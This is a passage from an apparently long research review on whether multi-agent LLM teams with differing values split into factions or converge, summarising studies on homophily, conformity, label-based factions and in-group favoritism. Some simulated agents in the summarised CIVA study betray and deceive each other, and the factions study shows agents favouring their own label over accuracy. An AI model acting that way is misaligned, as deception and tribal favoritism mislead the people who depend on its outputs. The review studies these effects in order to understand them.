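Finally, agents influence each other, so it matters when their values are measured. In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) showed an agent the answers of five others, some of which they had pushed to an extreme on one value, and measured how far the agent followed. For every point the others' average moved, Gemma 3 27B moved 0.61 points and Llama 3.3 70B moved 0.32. Some profiles in a mixed team will therefore change much faster than others. A score meant as a warning has to use profiles from before the first message, and later measurements can show whether the faultline is still there. Profiles taken from the team's discussion can't serve as a warning, because agents that have already split will write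 different things, and the score would describe that split rather than predict it.

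## Do agents with different values split or converge?

Agents with different values both split and converge. They tend to seek out agents that share their views, which can divide a community into separate conversations. But when they have to decide something together, they usually move towards one another's views, and some models abandon the position in their prompt. These findings are compatible because most studies that report splits measured contact between agents, while most that report convergence measured votes and opinions. A team could therefore form cliques and still agree on nearly everything.

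### Choosing partners who agree

In 1966, the psychologists Rokeach and Mezei tested whether people choose company by belief or by race. Each participant discussed an issue with four other people, two of the participant's own race and two of another. Within each pair, one person agreed with the participant and one disagreed. The participant then chose two of the four to have coffee with or, in a second version, to work with at a psychiatric hospital. *Mind the (Belief) Gap* (Borah, Houalla and Mihalcea, 2025) repeated both versions with language model agents.

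A random choice of two people out of four would have a one in six chance (about 17%) of producing the two who agreed. Human participants chose them 20–40% of the time for coffee and 58–62% of the time as coworkers. Averaged across both versions, GPT-3.5 chose them 93% of the time, Qwen 2.5 67% and Llama 3 66%. The preference stayed strong when the researchers replaced race with age, gender or an arbitrary group label, so shared belief mattered more to these agents than shared group membership.

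The preference can also make agents less accurate. In another experiment, agents had to judge whether sentences fitted a pattern and could check their answer against a source. In at least 70% of cases, they chose a source that shared their politics but was right only half the time over one that disagreed with their politics but was right 80% of the time. However, these are old models, and in the partner experiment each agent knew little about the others except their race and an opinion. Agents on a working team know more about each other, such as who writes reliable code.

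*On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity* studies communities in which agents choose whom to talk to. For 25 rounds, agents invited one another to one-on-one conversations and accepted or declined. All the agents ran on Llama 3.1 70B and drew their values from short stories about ethical dilemmas. When each agent had a single value, agents with similar values formed tight clusters, with few links between clusters. When each agent had two neighboring values from Schwartz's circle, clusters still formed, but some agents connected them.

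The likely reason is that the agents' values overlap. An agent with a single value shares it only with its own group. When each agent holds two neighboring values out of ten, there are ten possible pairs, and each pair shares a value with two others. For example, an agent that holds security and conformity shares conformity with one that holds conformity and tradition. These agents play the same role as the cross-cutting members in the simulations by Mäs and colleagues.

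The network findings rest on a visual comparison of three diagrams, with no statistical tests or measure of how separate the clusters were. Agents without assigned values formed clusters too, apparently at random, so clusters alone are not evidence of a value split. One of the single-value clusters also combined hedonism with conservation, which aren't neighbors on the circle.

Assigned values had only a modest effect on the rules that agents proposed for their community after these conversations. Agents that valued power or security were more likely to propose rules about hierarchy and order, but about 80% of the rules from agents with assigned values were still of one broad type, based on inclusion and consensus, compared with nearly 90% from agents without them.

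### Disagreement without division

Diversity can spread opinions out without separating the agents who hold them. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 991 simulations of a social network, most with 100 agents, and gave the agents Big Five personality profiles, which are only a stand-in for values here. One set of runs kept the average personality the same and changed only the variation between agents. The agents posted, replied and followed each other for 30 rounds, and every few rounds they privately rated their views on gun control and immigration from −3 to 3.

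| | Uniform personalities | Moderate variation | Diverse personalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of opinions | 0.49 | 1.26 | 1.58 |
| Replies between opposing sides | 4% | 17% | 18% |
| Links between agents on the same side | 84% | 68% | 65% |

(The last row converts Bin Tareaf's index of echo chambers into a percentage.)

The diverse groups disagreed most but were no more segregated than the moderate ones. In the uniform groups, only 14.5% of possible pairs held opposing views, so most links had to connect agents on the same side. This is largely why these groups look like echo chambers. Across all runs with the main model, Llama 3.1 8B, the opinions of linked agents were almost uncorrelated (−0.02), so agents were not more closely connected to those who thought like them.

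The effect of diversity also depends on the model. The effect was similar but weaker with Qwen2.5 14B. With Qwen2.5 7B, opinions varied slightly less in diverse groups than in moderate ones, although this model responded strongly to other changes in personality.

### Conflict without a difference in values

Some groups split because of what their members have in common. When Bin Tareaf raised the average level of agreeableness, the variance of opinions on gun control fell from 1.34 to 0.30, and one typical run ended with 98 agents on one side and 2 on the other. Raising neuroticism, the tendency towards worry and negative emotion, increased the variance to 2.71, and a typical run ended 51 to 49. Personalities varied slightly less in these neurotic groups than in the ordinary ones, so the two camps formed without any stronger differences in personality to create a faultline.

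*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with values. The researchers built a simulated community called CIVA, in which 25 GPT-4o agents compete for resources. Each day, each agent chooses one of three factories to work at and splits its output with the others there. Agents can also message each other, give away resources or attack each other, and any agent that runs out of resources drops out. The researchers used prompts to strengthen or weaken one Schwartz value in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the agents.

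Strengthening the value agents placed on power made them more likely to betray and deceive each other (correlation of 0.87 for both). It also fragmented communication. The largest set of agents whose messages could all reach one another, directly or through others, shrank from 95% of the community to 80%. The effects on the community were largest when at least 70% of agents had the altered value. At 100%, every agent had the same prompt about power, so differences in assigned values could not explain the conflict, but two agents that both want control still have a reason to fight.

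A minority can also do disproportionate damage. In CIVA, the community's survival changed abruptly once about 25% of agents (six of the 25) were given weaker benevolence. The setting exaggerates such effects because resources are scarce and agents depend on cooperation to survive. CIVA measures how well the community does as a whole and doesn't track which agents side together, so it provides evidence that values cause conflict but not that the conflict follows a value faultline.

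### Artificial consensus

Agents that start with different values often end up choosing the same option. In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) calls this artificial consensus when it happens regardless of the values in the agents' prompts, and suggests two causes. Agents running on the same model share the same training, so they may favor the same answer whatever role they play. A persuasive debate can also win agents over to a position that conflicts with their assigned values.

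Sela tested this with 120 deliberations about child welfare or housing policy. In each, three agents argued for different policies. Seven evaluators then read the debate and ranked the options from an assigned perspective, such as security, risk tolerance or simplicity, without seeing one another's rankings. In 50 of the deliberations, every agent ran on Mistral 7B. In the other 70, each evaluator ran on a different small model (7 to 9 billion parameters).

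The outcome was a concentration score for the evaluators' first choices,

(m − 7/3) / (7 − 7/3)

where m is the number of votes for the most popular option. The score would be 0 if seven votes could divide equally among three options, and it is 100% if all seven evaluators agree. Because m can be recovered from the score, the averages also translate into votes.

| | One model | Seven models |
|---|---|---|
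| Child welfare | 70.9% (5.6 votes out of 7) | 46.1% (4.5 votes) |
| Housing | 46.0% (4.5 votes) | 22.9% (3.4 votes) |

With seven votes and three options, the leading option always gets at least three, so the housing evaluators on different models disagreed nearly as much as they could. Public housing was the most popular choice in 23 of 25 deliberations with one model, but in only 12 of 35 with seven models, where rent control won 15. Mixing models had less effect on the outcome when one option was clearly attractive. An intensive family support program won all 25 single-model deliberations on child welfare and 32 of 35 with mixed models.

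The drop in concentration is large, but it doesn't show that the evaluators were expressing their assigned values. Three evaluators had the same security perspective but ran on different models, and they still diverged. Claude Sonnet 4, which rated how well each evaluator's reasoning reflected its perspective, gave one of the three an average of about 0.97 on child welfare and another 0.59. Sela also looked at pairs of perspectives that should conflict, such as security and risk tolerance. The two evaluators disagreed while both reasoning faithfully from their values in only 34% of cases.

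The mixed teams had more varied models, but their models were also matched to their roles. Sela first tested which model used the most words typical of each perspective and then assigned the roles based on the results. A comparison with randomly assigned models would show how much variety contributes by itself.

Evaluators that exchange views might converge more than these did. In an earlier version of the system, Sela showed them one another's critiques, and they abandoned their choices, typically for an option that nobody had criticized. In another version, a single counterargument destabilized them. But when Sela asked evaluators to check their own reasoning, none changed their vote in ten runs. Models of this size seem to either keep their position or abandon it entirely. Xu and colleagues found much milder convergence when agents saw each other's survey answers, perhaps because nobody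 was arguing with them.

### Which agent gives way

Agreement between two models is often one-sided. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had pairs of models assign blame in 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing those that had most divided commenters. The two models gave their verdicts at the same time. If they disagreed, each read the other's explanation and answered again, for up to four rounds. The researchers told the models to change their verdicts if necessary, but not just to reach agreement.

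| Pair | Agreed at once | Agreed later | Never agreed | Changed their first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | GPT 3.1%, Claude 28.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | about 50% | 38.5% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

(The published figure for immediate agreement between Claude and Gemini is 53.0%, but the row would then add up to 103%.)

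Depending on the pair, between 63% and 77% of the initial disagreements ended in agreement. Claude and Gemini gave way to each other about equally often. GPT-4.1 and Gemini reached agreement after an initial disagreement in 290 dilemmas, but GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six, so at least 284 of those agreements were on its original verdict. This matters because GPT-4.1 initially cleared the person asking in about 80% of cases or more, while Gemini did so in about half.

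None of the models had an assigned value, so these differences came from the models themselves. GPT-4.1 emphasized personal autonomy and honest communication more when explaining its verdicts, while the other two emphasized empathetic dialogue more. When a pair moved from disagreement to agreement, the overlap between the values in their explanations increased by 30–60%, compared with only 6–17% in debates that never reached agreement. The models may have persuaded each other to weigh the values differently, or a model that adopted a verdict may simply have adopted the reasons that came with it, without any change in how it would judge the next case.

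GPT-4.1's resistance also depended on the format. When the models spoke in turn, earlier verdicts from the same round strongly influenced both GPT-4.1 and Gemini, and influenced Claude less. *Conformity, Inertia, and Value Alignment in Multi-Turn LLM Deliberation* (2025), an earlier summary of the study, reports that taking turns substantially increased agreement, and that prompts which made the models more flexible often led them to diverge. This may be because two models that both give way in the same round can end up swapping positions.

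### Disagreement that no longer follows the roles

Discussion can also leave a team divided but change what divides it. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, built a team of three agents to schedule clinic appointments. The agents rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and the provider's overtime from 1 to 9. Each agent's role implied a different priority: waiting time for the intake agent, overtime for the provider agent and idle time for the scheduler.

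To measure whether the agents kept to their roles, the researchers converted the ratings into weights that add up to 1. They then took the weight each agent gave its own priority and subtracted the average weight the other two gave that priority. For example, if the intake agent gives waiting a weight of 0.5 and the others give it 0.4 and 0.3, the score is 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15. With three agents and four versions of the clinic's situation, there were 12 scores. The table shows how many were clearly positive, unclear or clearly negative after three rounds.

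| | Role difference remains | Unclear | Role difference reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| After exchanging ratings | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| After exchanging ratings and arguments | 1 | 8 | 3 |

A reversal means, for instance, that the intake agent ended up giving less weight to waiting than its teammates did. The prompts repeated each agent's role in every round, so the agents had not simply lost track of it. For comparison, the researchers moved all the ratings 35% of the way towards the average in each round, without querying the agents. All 12 role differences kept their direction, because this averaging always preserves the order of the ratings.

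The agents converged in some situations but not others. The differences between their weights shrank from 0.061 to 0.035 when the prompt contained no details about the clinic. But when the clinic was heading for a lot of overtime, the differences roughly doubled, from 0.022 to 0.045 after the agents exchanged ratings and to 0.043 after they exchanged arguments. These larger disagreements were often not the ones the agents' roles would suggest.

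This would be a serious problem for a faultline score. If a team converges, the score predicts a split that doesn't happen. If the team stays divided but the agents switch sides, the score may correctly predict a split but put agents on the wrong sides. The result comes from one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and larger models may be better at sticking to a role.

### The same discussion with different models

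*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) provides the best evidence that the outcome depends on the model. In each group, ten agents running on the same model discussed government subsidies for electric vehicles for 20 rounds. Each round, every agent wrote a statement that all the others could read, then answered the same six survey questions. The answers determined each agent's opinion score, from −1 (against subsidies) to 1 (in favor).

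In one experiment, five agents had personas strongly in favor of subsidies, such as a climate scientist who sees them as a moral necessity, and five had personas strongly against them. As a control, other groups answered the survey for 20 rounds without discussion. The table shows the standard deviation of final opinions, which would be 1 if half the agents were at each extreme.

| Model | Spread without discussion | Spread with discussion | Agents still on their original side after discussion |
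|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.67 | 0.71 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.58 | 0.39 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 60% |

Without discussion, every agent on every model stayed on its side. With discussion, the GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents remained in two separate camps, while the Claude Opus 5 camps largely dissolved. Among the Opus agents, 40% left their side. Half of those crossed to the other side, and the rest presumably ended exactly in the middle. These figures come from only three to five runs per model, but the gap between 0.75 and 0.18 is too large for a few unusual agents to explain.

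The control also helps to answer whether agents reject each other's views, as they do in the Flache and Mäs model. The overall spread among GPT-4.1 agents was greater without discussion than with it, although the agents in favor of subsidies moved from an average of 0.67 to 0.91 during the discussions, as they might if they were reacting against the other side. Answering the same survey repeatedly seems to have made GPT-4.1 more extreme, and hearing opponents limited this effect. The spread was slightly greater with discussion for Gemini, and for Claude Sonnet 5 in a test with milder personas, so rejection may play some part in those models.

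A group can stay divided without rejection if its members are attached strongly enough to their starting positions. In the test with milder personas, the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard model of opinion change, best fit the behavior of GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. It assumes that people average the opinions around them but keep returning partly to their original view. If that attachment is weak, the group comes close to consensus. In this model, as in other averaging models, the two sides can't move further apart.

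### When each outcome is more likely

Agents are most likely to stay split when their personas commit them firmly to opposing positions and they run on a model whose agents tend to keep their assigned positions. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues tested six models with milder personas, whose opinions were spread evenly between the two sides. Agents moved closer together on all six, with the spread falling from 0.47 to between 0.08 and 0.36. On Gemini 3.7 Flash, the final spread was 0.21 with the milder personas and 0.71 with the committed ones, which also started further apart. On Claude Opus 5, it was below 0.2 in both cases, so stronger personas do little to maintain a split if agents on that model readily change position.

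A model's family does not reliably predict whether it holds its position. With milder personas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest final spread and Claude Sonnet 5 the highest. Replacing one version with the next could therefore change whether a team splits, even if the prompts stay the same. However, the differences between models carry over from one subject to another. The six models' final spreads in discussions of a four-day working week correlated at 0.95 with their final spreads in discussions of electric vehicles.

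Letting agents choose whom to listen to preserves disagreement only in some models. In another version of the experiment, each agent named the peers it took seriously and then read only their statements. GPT-4.1 agents preferred peers with similar opinions, and their final spread was 0.44, compared with 0.34 when every agent read all the statements. Claude Sonnet 5 had a weaker preference, and its spread didn't increase. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had essentially no preference and converged either way. Agents therefore won't necessarily show the strong homophily that Borah and colleagues found in older models.

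Agents also need some initial disagreement for a split to persist. When they started with neutral opinions and personas that favored neither side, their final spread was about 0.03, even when they could choose whom to listen to. This doesn't rule out a split that begins from small differences, as in the Flache and Mäs simulations, because these agents had no opposing attributes that could line up. Telling agents which opinion group they belonged to had a stronger effect than selective attention. It raised the spread for GPT-4.1 from 0.47 to 0.58, but agents using the other five models did not end up more divided than they started.

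Convergence is more likely when all agents share a model, when every agent reads everything, or when agents speak in turn and can see what the others just said. It is also more likely when one option is clearly better, as in Sela's child welfare scenario. Such agreement isn't necessarily artificial, because agents with very different values can have good reasons to support the same policy.

Mixing models can make a team more likely to converge or more likely to split. If one agent runs on a model that rarely changes its position and the other agents change theirs easily, the team will probably converge on the first agent's position, just as Gemini usually moved to GPT-4.1's. A lasting split is more likely if two models that both rarely change position start on opposite sides, with at least two agents on each side. The same value profiles could therefore produce a consensus in one team and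 a lasting split in another, so a faultline score may need to be combined with a measure of how easily each agent changes its position.

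## Do agents split along visible labels instead of values?

Agents can split along visible labels even when the labels mean nothing and the task gives them no reason to take sides. The strongest evidence comes from Del Giudice and colleagues, who varied whether agents could see each teammate's model family. Agents formed groups that matched the family names when the names were visible, and those groups disappeared when the researchers removed the names. A team can therefore split without a value faultline, or split in a different place from the one its value profiles suggest.

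### An experiment with model names

Each team had 9, 12 or 25 agents from three, four or five open-weight model families (Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM). Some teams had equal numbers from each family, while others had more agents from one family than from the others. No agent had a persona or a private goal. In each round, every agent voted and sent a short message to two teammates of its choice. Agents could read only the messages that teammates had sent to them.

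The teams played two cooperative games, with 50 runs for each combination of settings. In the leader election, they had 20 rounds to give one candidate at least 75% of the votes. In the exclusion game, agents voted each round to remove a teammate, and about two-thirds of them had to name the same one. The team won if it shrank to the size of its smallest family within 20 rounds, or 30 rounds for teams of 25. A third task used GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of 198 graduate-level science questions. The agents again elected a leader, whose answer counted as the team's.

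In the unlabeled runs, agents could identify each other only by number. In the labeled runs, the prompt gave each agent its own family name and those of its teammates. In the mislabeled runs, the researchers shuffled the names so that every agent had a false one.

### How the study measured factions

Del Giudice and colleagues turned each run into an agreement graph, a network with an arrow from agent i to agent j if i ever contacted j. The weight of the arrow is

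w(i → j) = (times i contacted j and j's next vote matched i's) ÷ (times i contacted j)

For example, if an agent writes to a teammate four times and the teammate then votes the same way three times, the weight is 0.75.

The homophily ratio is the average weight for pairs with the same label divided by the average for pairs with different labels. A ratio of 1 means that labels make no difference. The ratio rises if teammates with the same label vote together. It also rises if agents write mostly to teammates who share their label, because pairs that never made contact count as 0.

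A team could have a high ratio without separating into groups, so the researchers also looked for communities, which are sets of agents with more links to each other than chance would produce. They used Louvain, a standard algorithm that does not take the labels as input. For this step, they weighted each link by the total number of matching votes, so frequent contact counted for more.

They then compared the communities with the labels using adjusted mutual information (AMI):

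AMI = (I − E) / (M − E)

Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing an agent's community reduces uncertainty about its label. E is the average of I when the labels are assigned at random, and M is the maximum of I. AMI is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance.

AMI falls quickly as the match between labels and communities gets worse. Suppose six agents carry one label, six carry another, and the twelve form two communities of six. If the communities match the labels except that one agent from each side has switched, ten of the twelve are where their label predicts, but AMI is only 0.30. If two from each side have switched, AMI is 0.01. The numbers depend on the number and size of the groups, but an AMI of 0.3 can reflect a fairly clear division by label.

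The researchers reported factionalism in an experiment only if its results passed four statistical tests, two on the homophily ratio and two on AMI. By this standard, all 24 labeled or mislabeled experiments in the two games showed factionalism, and none of the 12 unlabeled ones did. The table shows the range of average AMI scores across team sizes and compositions.

| | Leader election | Exclusion | Science questions |
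|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 | 0.00–0.05 |
| True family names | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 | 0.28–0.40 |
| Shuffled family names | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 | 0.17–0.31 |

(The first row compares communities with the agents' true families, and the other two compare them with the names the agents saw.)

The homophily ratio shows the same pattern. In teams of 12 with equal families, true names raised it from 1.16 to 1.74 in the leader election and from 1.04 to 2.98 in the exclusion game.

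### Shuffled names and colors

The mislabeled runs show that agents were following the names rather than a hidden similarity between models. In the two games, the communities matched the false names much better than the true families, for which AMI was between 0.03 and 0.29. The match with true families counted as factionalism in only two experiments, both with nine agents in families of four, three and two. With those family sizes, giving every agent a false name forces all members of one family to share the same one, so the true and false groupings overlap.

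The agents had little ability to detect a false label. When the researchers asked falsely labeled agents which model family they belonged to, the agents repeated the label in 78% of answers and gave their true family in 11%. Without a label, they named their own family correctly only 35% of the time.

Model names carry reputations, so agents might have trusted some families more than others. To rule this out, the researchers replaced the names with colors such as teal and maroon. The agents still formed factions in every color experiment. In the exclusion game with nine agents and equal families, shuffled colors produced an AMI of 0.95, compared with 0.69 for shuffled names. In the leader election, colors had a weaker effect than names (0.28 against 0.35).

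Another possibility is that agents recognize writing that resembles their own. The researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to its teammates' messages, and it was slightly higher for messages from the model's own true family, whatever their labels. But the probability a model assigned to a teammate's vote depended on the visible label, so writing style can't explain the factions.

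### What the labels cost

The table compares unlabeled teams with teams that saw true family names. Averaged over the two games, the labeled teams used 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens (the units of text that models produce), and their success rate was 81%, compared with 96% for unlabeled teams. The averages for rounds and success leave out the exclusion game with 25 agents, which was too hard for nearly every team.

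| Task | Agents | Success | Rounds | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader election | 9 | 100% → 96% | 6.9 → 9.8 | 91,000 → 161,000 |
| Leader election | 12 | 99% → 86% | 7.2 → 10.5 | 114,000 → 208,000 |
| Leader election | 25 | 99% → 84% | 7.9 → 10.9 | 216,000 → 403,000 |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% → 89% | 12.0 → 13.9 | 166,000 → 227,000 |
| Exclusion | 12 | 83% → 50% | 17.3 → 18.8 | 219,000 → 295,000 |
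| Exclusion | 25 | 8% → 0% | 29.9 → 30.0 | 623,000 → 711,000 |
| Science questions | 9 | 82% → 75% | 8.4 → 11.0 | 316,000 → 346,000 |
| Science questions | 12 | 72% → 64% | 12.6 → 14.5 | 395,000 → 430,000 |

One transcript from the science questions shows how a label can lead a team to a wrong answer. A Qwen agent had the right answer but decided to support another Qwen agent as leader, reasoning that Qwen models are usually reliable. It wrote to two Qwen teammates, received the same wrong answer from both, and adopted it. The team later elected one of those two teammates as leader and got the question wrong.

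The experiment shows that labels both created factions and worsened performance, but not that the factions worsened performance. In the leader election with equal families, AMI fell from 0.53 in teams of nine to 0.28 in teams of 25, yet the larger teams lost more of their success. Labels also gave the agents something else to discuss, and about 60% of messages in the 12-agent leader elections with true names mentioned a model family.

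### How far the result extends

Del Giudice and colleagues call their games "no-stakes" because no agent gains anything by supporting its own family, but the prompts are not entirely neutral. In the leader election, agents read that the leader will speak for the group and pass on orders from humans, which may encourage them to care who wins. One agent labeled as GPT wrote that supporting a Qwen leader would weaken the GPT agents' influence. In the exclusion game, the team has to shrink to the size of its smallest family, so a team of 12 with four families of three must end with three agents, which could be one whole family.

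The agents also knew little about each other. Any visible difference can help twelve strangers agree on a leader, and a label may have been the only one available at the start. In the partner experiment by Borah and colleagues, agents could see both a teammate's opinion and its group, and shared opinions mattered more to them than shared groups. Labels may therefore have less influence in teams whose members can see each other's views and work.

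All the models in the study were open-weight, and the tasks were text-only. More importantly for value faultlines, the researchers did not give the agents different values. In the unlabeled runs, differences between model families were not enough to divide a team over whom to elect or remove. Those runs don't show what would happen if the team had to choose between, say, privacy and safety.

### Labels and wrong answers

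Labels can also influence which answers an agent accepts. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer and showed them the same wrong answer from seven other participants. Without group labels, models switched from their own answer to the wrong one in 13.3% of trials. The table shows how this rate changed when all seven participants were labeled as members of the model's own group or of another group.

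| Type of group | Wrong answer from own group | Wrong answer from other group |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary (blue or green) | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| Model family | 16.4%* | 6.9% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8%* |

(An asterisk marks a rate that is not significantly different from 13.3%.)

For arbitrary groups and model families, distrust of outsiders had a larger effect than loyalty to the model's own group. This happened to make the models more accurate, because the majority was always wrong, but it would make them less accurate if the other group were right. When a model's own group gave a wrong answer and one member of the other group was correct, the model adopted the wrong answer even more often, in 21.4% of trials.

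Most of these effects disappeared when Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason before answering. The rate fell to 6.7% without labels, 8.1% when the majority came from the model's own group and 5.6% when it came from another group, and the differences were no longer significant overall. But the agents in the leader election still formed factions, even though they also reasoned at length. One likely explanation is that reasoning helps when there is a correct answer to work out, and the question of who should lead doesn't have one. Many disputes over values also lack an answer that an agent can check, so reasoning may not stop a team from splitting by label.

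Persona descriptions can have a similar effect to labels. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had persona agents answer a question alone, then showed those that answered correctly two different wrong answers, one from a teammate with a similar persona and one from a teammate with a dissimilar persona. Agents running on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B switched to the similar teammate's answer more often than to the dissimilar one's. This bias grew as the difference in similarity between the two teammates increased, and it was closest to zero when the researchers hid both personas.

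These personas covered many attributes, including age, occupation, interests and personality, and agents responded to how similar the personas were overall. Agents could presumably respond the same way to values written into visible personas. A value faultline would then be easy for them to act on, since they could read who shared their values.

### Labels or experience?

Psychologists have known since Henri Tajfel's experiments around 1970 that people favor members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. Lee tested this with language model agents in two studies from 2026. One, *Toward a social psychology of AI*, found that agents favor their own arbitrary group when they allocate resources, according to Chen's *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026). The other, *Language model agents show in-group trust bias invisible to standard behavioural audits*, switched labels on and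 off in 500-turn simulations and found that trust within groups is self-reinforcing.

Chen argues that such studies overstate the effect of labels because an agent gives up nothing by being generous to its own group. To test this, Chen put eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. Each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Favoritism is the points given to the agent's own group minus those given to the other group. Twelve of 15 OpenAI models showed strong favoritism based on the label alone, with a median of about 6 points. When agents could keep points for themselves, the median fell to about 2.

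Experience had a larger effect once giving had a cost. Ten rounds of earlier allocations added about 3.5 to 8 points of favoritism in 11 of the 15 models. The effect extended to strangers who had the same labels but had never taken part. Chen replaced the agents' real history with invented ones and found that the agents were largely copying what they had seen their group do. Favoritism nearly vanished when everyone in the invented history had shared equally, and all 15 models favored the other group when their own group had done so in the history.

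A label can still start this process if agents slightly favor their own group in the first few rounds, which creates a record for them to copy later. GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, so its groups never built a record of favoritism. But when Astra saw an invented history in which each group favored itself, it favored its own by 5.6 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved much like Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 also split points evenly but showed only 0.8 points of favoritism after the invented history. Some recent models therefore seem less likely to start a split along arbitrary labels, and the factions among open-weight models may not appear in teams that use these recent models.

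The size of these effects is uncertain for some models. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose reduced the effect of experience in GPT-4.1 mini from 3.8 points to about zero. The effect stayed above 2 points under all four wordings in the nine stronger models.

Chen also argues that agents may keep favoring their group after the labels disappear simply because they remember which teammates belonged to it, whereas Lee interprets this favoritism as a lasting group bias. When Chen hid the labels and renamed the teammates, favoritism fell to about zero in 14 of 15 models.

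Values could become more important as a team gains experience. When a teammate's record conflicted with its group's, 11 of the 15 models went by the teammate's own record, giving more to a generous outsider than to a stingy member of their own group. Agents with different values may build up different records, so such models could come to favor teammates whose behavior matches their own values. The four smallest models judged teammates by their group instead. Even a stronger model might extend a bad experience with two Qwen agents to a third it has never met.

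### Trust and opinions can divide differently

Agents can split in trust without splitting in opinions. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) simulated populations of 100 simple learners, not language models. Each learner has opinions on several issues and a level of trust in every other learner. It moves towards the opinions of those it trusts and away from the opinions of those it distrusts. Agreement increases trust, and disagreement reduces it.

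The researchers gave each learner one of two arbitrary labels and made some of the learners biased. If h measures how much a learner agrees with a message, a biased learner reacts as if the value were h + b when the sender has the same label, and h − b when the sender has the other label. The outcome depended on the size of the bias b and on how many learners had it:

- With little or no bias, the population still split into two camps, but the camps had nothing to do with the labels.
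- When all the learners had a moderate bias, both trust and opinions followed the labels.
- When half the learners had a strong bias, trust followed the labels but opinions did not. On a scale from −1 to 1, the match between opinions and labels was 0.03, compared with 0.60 when all learners had a moderate bias.

(A bias in favor of the other label produced a confused state with no consistent camps.)

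To check whether these rules resemble a language model's behavior, Caticha and colleagues measured how single messages changed one model's opinions and trust. The direction of change matched the rules in 95% of 550 tests on opinions and 86% of 712 tests on trust. These results support the rules for single messages, but nobody has yet shown that a population of language model agents reaches the end states the rules produce. If it does, a team could agree on what to do when it has already divided over whom to trust. Researchers who look only at votes could then miss the division, and those who look only at messages could miss the agreement.

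### Agreement within families without labels

Agents from the same model family may also form a block because they tend to give the same answers. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) built mixed teams with equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents. The agents answered math and multiple-choice questions alone, then revised their answers twice after reading what the others had written. In teams of six or more, two agents from the same family gave the same final answer about 82% of the time, compared with 76% for two agents from different families.

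Labels can't explain this gap, because the prompts identified teammates only as numbered agents. Every agent could also read all the others' answers, so the families couldn't form separate conversations. The most likely cause is shared training. The gap was largest on math problems, where it reached 15 percentage points in teams of six, and smaller on multiple-choice questions, which have only four possible answers.

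This result is consistent with the finding that unlabeled teams formed no factions. Models from one family have a reason to agree on a math problem, but no obvious reason to prefer the same numbered agent as leader. Questions about values are probably more like the math problems, since model families differ on some hard trade-offs. A team could therefore divide by family on such a question without visible labels, and value profiles might predict that division. But the six-point gap is small, and agents from different families also agreed on most questions, so the result is evidence that models from one family tend to answer alike, not that teams split.

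### What a score based only on values would miss

A score that uses only value profiles can be correct about a team's values and still predict the wrong split. In Team 1 of the earlier four-agent example, A and B are on one side of all three values, and C and D are on the other. But if A and C are labeled Qwen, B and D are labeled Gemma, and the agents split by label, the actual groups are A and C against B and D. The AMI between the predicted and actual groups is −0.5, which is worse than chance.

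Adding the label to the profile as a fourth attribute doesn't necessarily fix this. With equal weights, Fau still puts A with B, because the three values together count for more than the label. The predicted split changes only if the label's weight is more than √3, or about 1.7. If all ten of Schwartz's values divided the team the same way, the threshold would be √10, or about 3.2. No study has established how much weight agents give a label compared with a value, and Chen's results suggest that it varies by model and changes as agents gain experience. It is safer to score values and labels separately and compare the divisions they predict.

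If visible labels and values divide the team in the same way, a value-based score will predict the right groups even if the agents respond only to the labels. Hiding the labels, or shuffling them so that they no longer match the values, would show which the agents were following.

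## Does a split hurt the team's work, and what reduces it?

A split can hurt an agent team's work, but mixing different agents doesn't reliably make a team worse. Subgroups in a mixed team can work against each other, for example by undoing each other's changes, or the team can take too long to decide. Faultline theory predicts both problems. A mixed team can also settle quickly on a bland compromise that is worse than what its best member would have done alone. This happens when agents give way too easily, so a remedy for conflict can make the problem worse.

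### Do mixed teams perform worse?

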